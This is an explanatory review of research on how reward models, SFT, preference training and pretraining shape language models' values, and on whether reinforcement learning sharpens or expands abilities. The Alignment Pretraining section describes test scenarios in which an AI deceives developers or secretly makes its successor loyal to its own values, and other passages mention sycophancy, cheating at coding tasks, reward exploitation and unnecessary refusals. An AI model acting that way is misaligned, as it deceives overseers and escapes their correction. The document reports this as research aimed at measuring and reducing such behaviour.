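Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 billion to 10 billion parameters, using the same small preference datasets. They tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is better. In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on the benchmark's leaderboard had started from a Llama 3 model. Replacing the Llama model with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%. The preference data was the same, so the gain must have come from what the starting model had already learned.

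Not all of that learning happened in pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues also built reward models from successive versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The one built from the base model scored 72.9, and the one built from the version trained with Tulu 3's SFT scored 84.2. Scores then fell slightly, to 81.6 with the version after DPO and 80.2 with the final version. SFT apparently improves a model's ability to judge answers as well as write them.

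But two reward models can be equally accurate on a benchmark and still favor different things on questions it leaves out.

### Love and freedom

A group at Oxford led by Brian Christian looked for such differences. They ask a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-word answers without sampling. In 2025 they found a difference between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love," while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom."

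Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To measure values from the scores, they used psychologists' lists of words for agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success," "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with other people ("friends," "love"). Scoring the full vocabulary on every question would have taken too much computing, so for the main comparison they scored only nouns from the lists.

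When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing. A reward model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would not show this reversal. Such a bias may explain some of the results from a second list, of moral terms. The family that ranked words for authority, loyalty or sanctity higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, so those differences are less convincing evidence about values.

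Both model families gave high scores to communion words such as "love", but Gemma-based models favored them more. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the pretrained models, before any assistant training. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively high probabilities to agency words as answers to what the best thing is, and Gemma 2 2B did the same for communion words. They then worked out what reward would turn Gemma's assistant into Llama's. This reward, like DPO's implicit reward, depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each answer.

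This log ratio alone can give large scores to tokens that neither model is likely to produce. If one model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, three times as large as for a word with a probability of 5% in one model and 50% in the other. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so that a word counts only if at least one model might produce it. By this measure, "Freedom" ranked first among the 85,517 tokens that the two models share, and only a formatting mark ranked below "Love". "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 assistant with a Gemma 2 assistant, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

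### How many comparisons it takes to offset the bias

The ten reward models came from several developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from the Gemma 2B and Llama 3B assistants, using identical data and settings. On a collection of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 steps, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families." After that it stayed about the same. At 16 comparisons per step, the models had not yet gone through the whole collection once when the gap stopped narrowing, so a lack of new comparisons didn't cause the plateau.

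The researchers then used a different dataset and varied its size from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The source of the data made little difference, but offsetting the gap between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 comparisons. Meta collected 1.4 million for Llama 2, so a large developer might remove this particular bias without trying to.

Other biases may be harder to train away. A reward model they built on Qwen 2.5 3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the others did not narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons and remained after about 100,000. Another team's Gemma- and Llama-based reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team used a training method designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the bias too.

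The case that reward models inherit values from pretraining is strong, but how much this matters in practice is less certain. Christian and colleagues trained only an adapter for each network, which may have limited how much the comparisons could change it. They also did not train any policies on their reward models, so they did not measure whether a reward model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" produces an assistant that gives noticeably different advice. The bias might survive because the labels contain no evidence against it. People's choices between two recipes or two pieces of code give no information about whether freedom is better than love, so a reward model can predict them equally well with or without the bias.

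### How an assistant gets its stances

The same question applies to the policy, which also starts from a pretrained model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions throughout post-training. At regular intervals they gave each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. They sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

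They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two popular datasets, either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of that change happened in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. In both cases the model moved toward the stances in its training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, although both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

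This is good evidence that SFT can set a model's stances quickly, but it doesn't show that preference labels didn't influence them. The researchers think WildChat is mostly neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral, refusal-style answers. OpenAI had trained its ChatGPT models with RLHF, so a model that imitates their answers may indirectly pick up a habit that human comparisons helped create.

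Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on preferences, using PPO with a separate reward model, DPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Training on the human comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 assistant hardly changed the models' stances on abortion. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset labeled by an AI.

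| Topic | PPO: supportive | PPO: neutral | DPO: supportive | DPO: neutral | SimPO: supportive | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | −5 | +7 | −13 | +11 | −10 |
| Immigration | +11 | −10 | +2 | −12 | +18 | −17 |
| Climate change | +20 | −18 | +1 | −10 | +27 | −24 |

The researchers describe the drift from preference training as minimal or nonexistent, which seems too strong for UltraFeedback. SimPO moved the models' support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca moved support on immigration, and all three methods reduced neutrality on all three topics. A fairer summary is that preference training usually changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did, and made the models somewhat more opinionated.

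### Comparisons that contrast values

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the changes were small because of the datasets. They classified the stances in the two preference datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in length, tone or writing style. The labels therefore gave a model little information about which position to take.

To test this, they took 9,453 prompts from the two datasets and had a Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. In one version of the data, every label favored the supportive answer, and in the other, every label favored the opposing one. They then trained the smaller Llama model on each version.

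The same preference labels could have a large effect or none, depending on the algorithm. When the labels favored support for immigration, DPO raised the supportive share by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO did not change it. When the labels favored opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way, because few of its answers had been opposed to begin with. The researchers attribute PPO's failure to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. But the penalty may not fully explain the failure, because PPO had moved the same stance by 11 points on UltraFeedback, where the answers contrast much less. The reward model or the training settings may have been at fault.

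This dataset was synthetic and unusually one-sided, but real preference data can also change a model's values if someone selects it for contrast. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. They searched six public preference datasets, including the two from *Value Drifts*, for pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to one of these values. They found enough pairs to build a separate set of 4,000 for each of 49 values, but too few for the other 17. DPO on one of these sets consistently moved a model toward the intended value. Public datasets therefore contain contrasts between values, but these are mixed in with many comparisons about other things.

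A model's earlier training also affects how much the same comparisons change it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, using mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mixture left each copy close to where it started, and an extreme copy returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the labels opposed its leaning.

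Balanced labels behave this way because, when half of them favor each answer, training pushes the two answers' rewards toward equality. Under the formula for the best policy, equal rewards leave the odds between the answers unchanged from the reference model. Balanced demonstrations, by contrast, train a model to give each answer half the time. Preference labels from people who disagree could also leave the odds unchanged. If labelers split evenly on immigration, the reward will be neutral, and the policy will keep whatever leaning it had from pretraining and SFT.

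### Changing how pretraining text portrays AI

These experiments all began with a finished base model, so they couldn't measure what pretraining contributes to a policy's values. *Alignment Pretraining* did this by pretraining several models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to know whether a model that learns from many descriptions of dangerous AI becomes more likely to act like one. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and changed only the material about AI:

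- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the pretraining text.
- Two other models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents. In one case the documents described AIs choosing to misbehave in high-stakes situations, and in the other they described AIs choosing to behave well.

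The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 scenarios and held out the other 1,503. All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option when its prompt described it as an AI.

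| AI material in pretraining | Main scenarios: base model | Main scenarios: after post-training | Held-out scenarios: base model | Held-out scenarios: after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |

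Adding documents about aligned AI lowered the base model's misalignment rate on the main scenarios by 36 percentage points, and most of that benefit remained after post-training, when the difference was 29 points. Post-training alone lowered the unfiltered model's rate by only 4 points. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the one with the added documents.

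The documents about misaligned AI made the base model slightly worse on the main scenarios, but after post-training it was better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer concept of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. When they added the same kind of documents only near the end of base training, however, the model was still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, with a rate of about 47%. What a model learns in pretraining can evidently still affect it after post-training, but the effect may reverse. Some traits don't persist, as post-training removed most of the differences between the models on a test of traits such as narcissism.

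Influencing values also may not require training on the scale of pretraining. In another version, the researchers added only 500 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, in a short stage at the end of base training. That model's misalignment rate was 14% after post-training, nearly as low as when they added ten times as much throughout base training. The documents did have to be relevant. Stories about virtuous AIs, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well.

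The experiment has two important limits as evidence about preference labels. Post-training used SFT and DPO, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so it did not test the full RLHF pipeline. Its safety examples also mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic content, while the scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The experiment therefore compared pretraining documents written for these scenarios with preference data about other topics. Two finished models from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, chose the misaligned option only 13% to 14% of the time with the same kind of prompt, although neither was trained on the special documents. They differ from the experiment's 6.9-billion-parameter models in many ways, but their scores suggest that a model can reach a low rate without those documents.

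### Weak labels or too little contrast

Preference labels might shape values only weakly, or the common datasets might contain little about values. The second explanation fits more of the evidence. DPO moved stances by half the scale when the labels contrasted them, and 4,000 selected pairs from ordinary datasets were enough to move a model toward a chosen value. Where labels had little effect, there is usually reason to think they didn't address the value in question, as with the one-word answers, the political stances in *Value Drifts* and the power-seeking scenarios.

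The lack of contrast is also easy to explain, since developers mostly asked labelers which answer was more helpful or less harmful. Leike and colleagues had also explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow. Nobody designed these datasets to teach values, so they are poor evidence that comparisons can't teach them.

Still, labels can be weak when they go against what a model already favors. In both *Value Drifts* and the experiment with partisan survey answers, DPO only partly overcame the model's starting point. A reinforcement-learning method did worse in some of the survey runs, where no mixture of labels could bring an extreme model back to the middle. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning compares answers the model itself produces, and there is nothing to compare if the model always gives the same answer.

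Ordinary preference data can also shift values that nobody meant to change. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked Olmo 3 7B Instruct through post-training and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They could also predict the DPO changes fairly well from the dataset, without training a model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.74. A longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, describes the test, which uses about 44,000 requests to cover 265 values. Each answer shows which of two values the model puts first. The largest changes came in the last round of SFT and in DPO.

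This seems to conflict with *Value Drifts* because the two studies measured different things. A model can keep the same opinion of abortion while becoming more willing to help with a risky request. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* acknowledges that many of its value scores largely reflect how often a model refuses, because the answers that best express values such as respect for intellectual property are often refusals. In the paper's second test, which had no refusals, the safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together, though less closely.

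### Helpfulness, style and refusals

Christian and colleagues write that RLHF effectively changes style, tone and the avoidance of harmful content, but that biases in values persist. They did not test the first part of that claim, but InstructGPT's lead over its own SFT model supports it for helpfulness and style, as do the AlpacaEval gains of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 after DPO. Preferred and rejected answers also differ most in these qualities, so the low-contrast explanation would predict larger effects on them than on values.

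Preference training can also change how readily a model agrees with its user. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined which questions 29 families of models gave in on when a user disagreed. The base models' patterns barely resembled those of the released versions, with a median similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. For Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, similarity to the released version was between 0.39 and 0.89 after SFT and between 0.78 and 0.97 after DPO. Post-training made some models more sycophantic overall and others less, but it mostly determined which questions they gave in on.

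Preference training affects refusals, but not always as intended. DPO made Olmo 3 comply with more harmful requests and lowered the safety score of the smaller Tulu 3 model. Good refusal behavior may not need preference training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only SFT after pretraining. These models performed much like the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning, on tests of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, misaligned choices and cheating at coding tasks. Google DeepMind did not expect this result and cautions that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

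## Whether optimizing a reward can go beyond the pretrained model

Reinforcement learning could improve a model by raising the frequency of good outputs it already produces, which researchers call sharpening. It could also teach the model to produce outputs it would almost never have produced otherwise. The reward deserves more of the credit if reinforcement learning can add abilities in this way, because if it only sharpens, pretraining set the limit on what an assistant can do.

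Most tests of this question use rewards based on something a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. These tests are evidence about what optimization can do in general, but only indirect evidence about reward models trained on human comparisons.

### Counting successes over many tries

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

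pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 64 tries about 47% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate on a single try from 1% to 47%, the gain need not be a new ability, because the base model could already do as well with 64 tries and someone to recognize the right answer. Sharpening should therefore raise pass@1 (the success rate on a single try) but not pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k tries) for large k, while expansion should raise both.

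Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on math problems, without SFT. The table shows the percentage of 120 problems from the AIME math contest that each model solved at least once.

| Tries per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
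| Base model | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |

The trained model did about as well in one try as the base model did in four. It led by eight or nine points with up to 64 tries each, but had no lead at 256. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 and concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

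Scores at large k can overstate the base model's ability, though. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems at least once in 256 tries. Models don't guess at random, but the base model gave a wider variety of final answers, and some of the successes that took it many tries may be luck.

### Sharpening without a reward

If reinforcement learning only favors what a model already considers likely, it should be possible to get the same improvement without a reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method they call power sampling. It raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is equivalent to using each answer's log-probability as its reward and setting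 β to one third in the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty.

Lowering the temperature, the usual setting for a model's randomness, sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, which can give a different result from sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose a model has two ways to start its answer. It picks the first 40% of the time, and this always leads to the same answer. It picks the second 60% of the time, and this leads to two different answers with a probability of 30% each. Raising the probabilities of the two starts to the fourth power favors the second start by about five to one. Doing the same to the probabilities of the complete answers favors the first start, with 61% of the probability, because it leads to the single most likely answer. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning, where a step can look promising but lead only to unlikely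 conclusions.

The algorithm approximates the sharpened distribution because listing every possible answer is infeasible. It has the model write part of an answer, picks a random point in the text and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps one of the two versions, favoring the more probable one. With ten rewrites for every block of 192 tokens, the algorithm uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

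The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. MATH500 is a sample of the MATH benchmark, HumanEval contains programming problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. Karan and Du trained the comparison model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
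|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| GRPO on math problems | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |

Power sampling recovered 86% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500, and it scored higher on programming than reinforcement learning did. In a test with a math-specialized version of the model, it also kept the variety of the base model's answers. Its pass@k was higher than that of the model trained with GRPO for every k above 1.

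This is impressive for a method with no training, reward or answer checker. But more than half of the gain on MATH500 came from lowering the temperature alone, and the programming comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning because the GRPO model was trained only on math. Karan and Du's method also beat GRPO on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but this means little because GRPO barely improved that model's math and made its programming worse.

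AlpacaEval is the test most relevant to RLHF because it measures a judge's preferences. Power sampling added only 1.5 points on it, while preference training added at least 20 points to Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. The models differ, but one would expect a large gap from the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, in which a model's own probabilities poorly predicted which summaries people liked.

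### Replies to power sampling

On harder problems, power sampling has done much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested it with two sizes of Qwen3 on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, where it scored about 5 to 14 points below reinforcement learning and did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three models, partly because their ordinary sampling already used a lowered temperature, which left less for power sampling to add. The method also worked poorly for long answers. For the smaller model, the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

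Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, made the comparison fairer by using reinforcement learning in both cases. They trained copies of the same models to give either correct answers or answers to which the original model assigned high probability. Training for correct answers raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on Math-500 from 58% to 67%. Training for probable answers first raised it from 58% to 64%, but it had fallen to 20% by the end of training.

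The collapse was caused by response length. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the most probable answers tend to be short ones that leave out the reasoning. When Mittal and colleagues made all responses the same length during training, the collapse disappeared. The sharpening reward had kept rising while accuracy fell, so the algorithm was successfully optimizing the wrong goal. They conclude that power sampling works better when it doesn't fully reach its goal. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with learned rewards.

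These replies refute a narrow version of the sharpening claim, that a model's own probabilities are enough to pick out its best answers. A correct answer may be one of the model's rarer ones, and raising every probability to the fourth power then makes it even rarer. The replies don't rule out a broader version, in which reinforcement learning only makes existing answers more frequent but needs the reward to determine which ones. If this version is right, the reward selected among answers the model could already give after pretraining.

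### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where in an answer the trained model's advantage comes from. They had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 on the AIME problems.

Every answer written this way started with "Alright," the trained model's habitual first word. Forcing only that first word on the base model recovered 35% of the gain, which is strong evidence that the base model was already capable of some of the improvement. The tokens borrowed later in the answer added more than the first word did, and they were hard to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule lowered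 accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

That 4% comes to about 250 choices in an answer of average length, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterward. The result resembles Lin and colleagues' finding that a chat model and its base model disagree at only a few percent of positions. In both cases the base model can write most of the text, but the remaining choices aren't necessarily easy.

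With 256 tries, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61% for the trained model. The combination led the base model by a similar margin, but with less statistical certainty. The trained model had apparently learned useful choices that its own pass@256 score didn't fully reflect, possibly because its answers had become less varied. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it learned new ways of reasoning, because the combination is a different system from either model, and 256 tries can't show everything the base model could write.

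### Results that look like expansion

The loss of variety may be a fault of the usual training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average success rate, so raising one problem from 1% to 2% is worth only a fiftieth as much as raising another from 50% to 100%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximizing the average logarithm of the success rate, which makes the two improvements equally valuable. The logarithm also has a direct connection to pass@k:

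log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, so increasing log p means improving pass@k for every k at once, with less weight on larger k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The new method, MaxRL, includes more terms as the model makes more attempts at each problem. In practice this requires only a small change, dividing each update by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number of attempts.

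The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and another with MaxRL, then had the base model and both trained models answer each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME 4,096 times. The base model solved 23 problems at least once. The GRPO model also solved 23, gaining one and losing another. The MaxRL model solved 27, including every problem the other two solved and three that neither did.

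Those three problems are weak evidence of a new ability. They rest on 15 correct answers out of 12,288, or about one in 800, when random guessing would be right one time in 1,000. The researchers point out that the base model gave the text of the 15 answers a very low probability, but they compared these answers with wrong ones the base model had written itself, which would naturally get a higher probability. A better comparison would have been with the MaxRL model's wrong answers. The stronger evidence is that MaxRL raised pass@k above the base model's in most of the main tests, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model's range.

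*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, reports a larger effect on a task closer to what reward models are for. The company trained a language model, GLM 4.5 Air, to search medical abstracts and write a report answering a question. A report's score depended on how many required facts it contained. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the average score rose from 66 to 85. The better of two reports by the trained model scored higher on average than the best of sixteen by the original model.

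Databricks interprets this as expansion, but sixteen tries are too few to be sure. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model was still well ahead at 64 tries but had lost its lead by 256. The same problem affects a second Databricks test, which asks models to identify a person or thing from several clues. The trained model solved 37% of the questions that the original model had failed sixteen times, getting each right at least once in sixteen tries. But a model that solves a question 4% of the time will fail sixteen times in a row more often than not, so the original model could probably already solve some of these questions.

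### How many successes training needs

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only if the model sometimes tries it and succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often that has to happen. They pretrained small language models from scratch on nine million simple puzzle games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, switching tools is usually best. They controlled how likely a model was to try switching by changing how often the pretraining games showed it.

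When the switch was common enough in pretraining, reinforcement learning made the models better at choosing when to use it. When the switch was very rare, training made it rarer still, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. In between, the outcome was almost all or nothing. Of 210 training runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules and 53 learned to switch for all nine.

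The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the model would switch and win at least once, which the researchers calculated from the base model before training. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning it, compared with one in ten for 10 groups and nine in ten for 80. The total number of attempts mattered less. With about 100,000 attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded when each group had 4 attempts, but only one of ten did when each had 256, because the attempts then covered only 400 problems, few of which had a changed lock.

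The boundary between sharpening and expansion therefore depends on the training budget. No run learned one especially rare switch with the original budget, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much training. The threshold of 35 is specific to this toy world, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, but the principle probably applies more widely.

The experiment also shows how training can do more than reweight each answer separately. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to try something else when the usual tool fails. The formula for the best policy treats each response to each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Success on some problems can therefore make a behavior more likely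 on others where the model has never tried it.

### Whether SFT comes first

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training stage before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning at different points along the way. On grade-school math problems, after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18%. It also raised pass@32, which the researchers count as expansion. When they followed the usual order and did SFT first, that stage greatly increased pass@32. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32.

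They suggest that SFT had already taught the model how to solve these problems, so reinforcement learning could only refine what it knew. That is plausible. From about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onward, the model scored roughly as well on pass@32 with reinforcement learning alone as with SFT first, and SFT on about 23 different solutions per problem did better than either. Imitation could therefore also produce the apparent expansion, given enough good examples.

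SFT can't fully explain sharpening either, because the model that lost its lead in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had not been through SFT. That model kept its lead well past 32 tries, so Bansal and colleagues might also have found less expansion if they had tested more tries.

Pretraining still strongly affected how much reinforcement learning could add. Reinforcement learning worked less well on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text to pretraining substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning, but making the model four times larger did not. Early in pretraining, some runs improved while others with the same settings failed, much as in the puzzle games.

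### What carries over to learned rewards

None of these experiments trained a model on a reward learned from human comparisons, and several differences make expansion harder with such a reward. One difference is that a learned reward is noisier. A program that checks math answers is almost always right, but InstructGPT's reward model predicted a labeler's choice only about 70% of the time. This noise matters most for rare outputs. Suppose one response in a thousand is excellent, and the reward model gives it a top score but also mistakenly gives top scores to 1% of ordinary responses. Then about ten of every eleven top-scoring responses are ordinary, and training mostly reinforces those.

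Learned rewards are also least reliable on responses unlike any that people have compared, which is where any expansion beyond the pretrained model would have to happen. Mittal and colleagues note that the KL penalty has drawn the most interest for tasks without a checkable answer, where policies can exploit the reward, while many developers leave it out for math. But in the puzzle games, a strong penalty raised the number of successful groups a run needed by about half.

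Developers also tend to train for less time on learned rewards. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 256,000 responses, while the Qwen models trained with MaxRL generated about 4 million. If a model needs a certain number of successes to learn a rare behavior, a shorter run will discover fewer such behaviors. RLHF also normally follows SFT, the order in which Bansal and colleagues found sharpening. It is therefore plausible that ordinary RLHF mostly sharpens. Anthropic's 2022 assistant did about as well as best-of-64 sampling, or better, which is consistent with this.

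When every answer in a group is wrong, a program that only marks answers right or wrong gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing. A learned reward model can still give the closest answer a higher score, and so lead the policy step by step toward something it would never have reached by chance. Human labels helped the Enduro agent of 2017 in this way. The robot that learned a backflip that year had no pretraining, so a reward learned from people can add abilities when the policy has an environment to practice in and people keep judging what it does.
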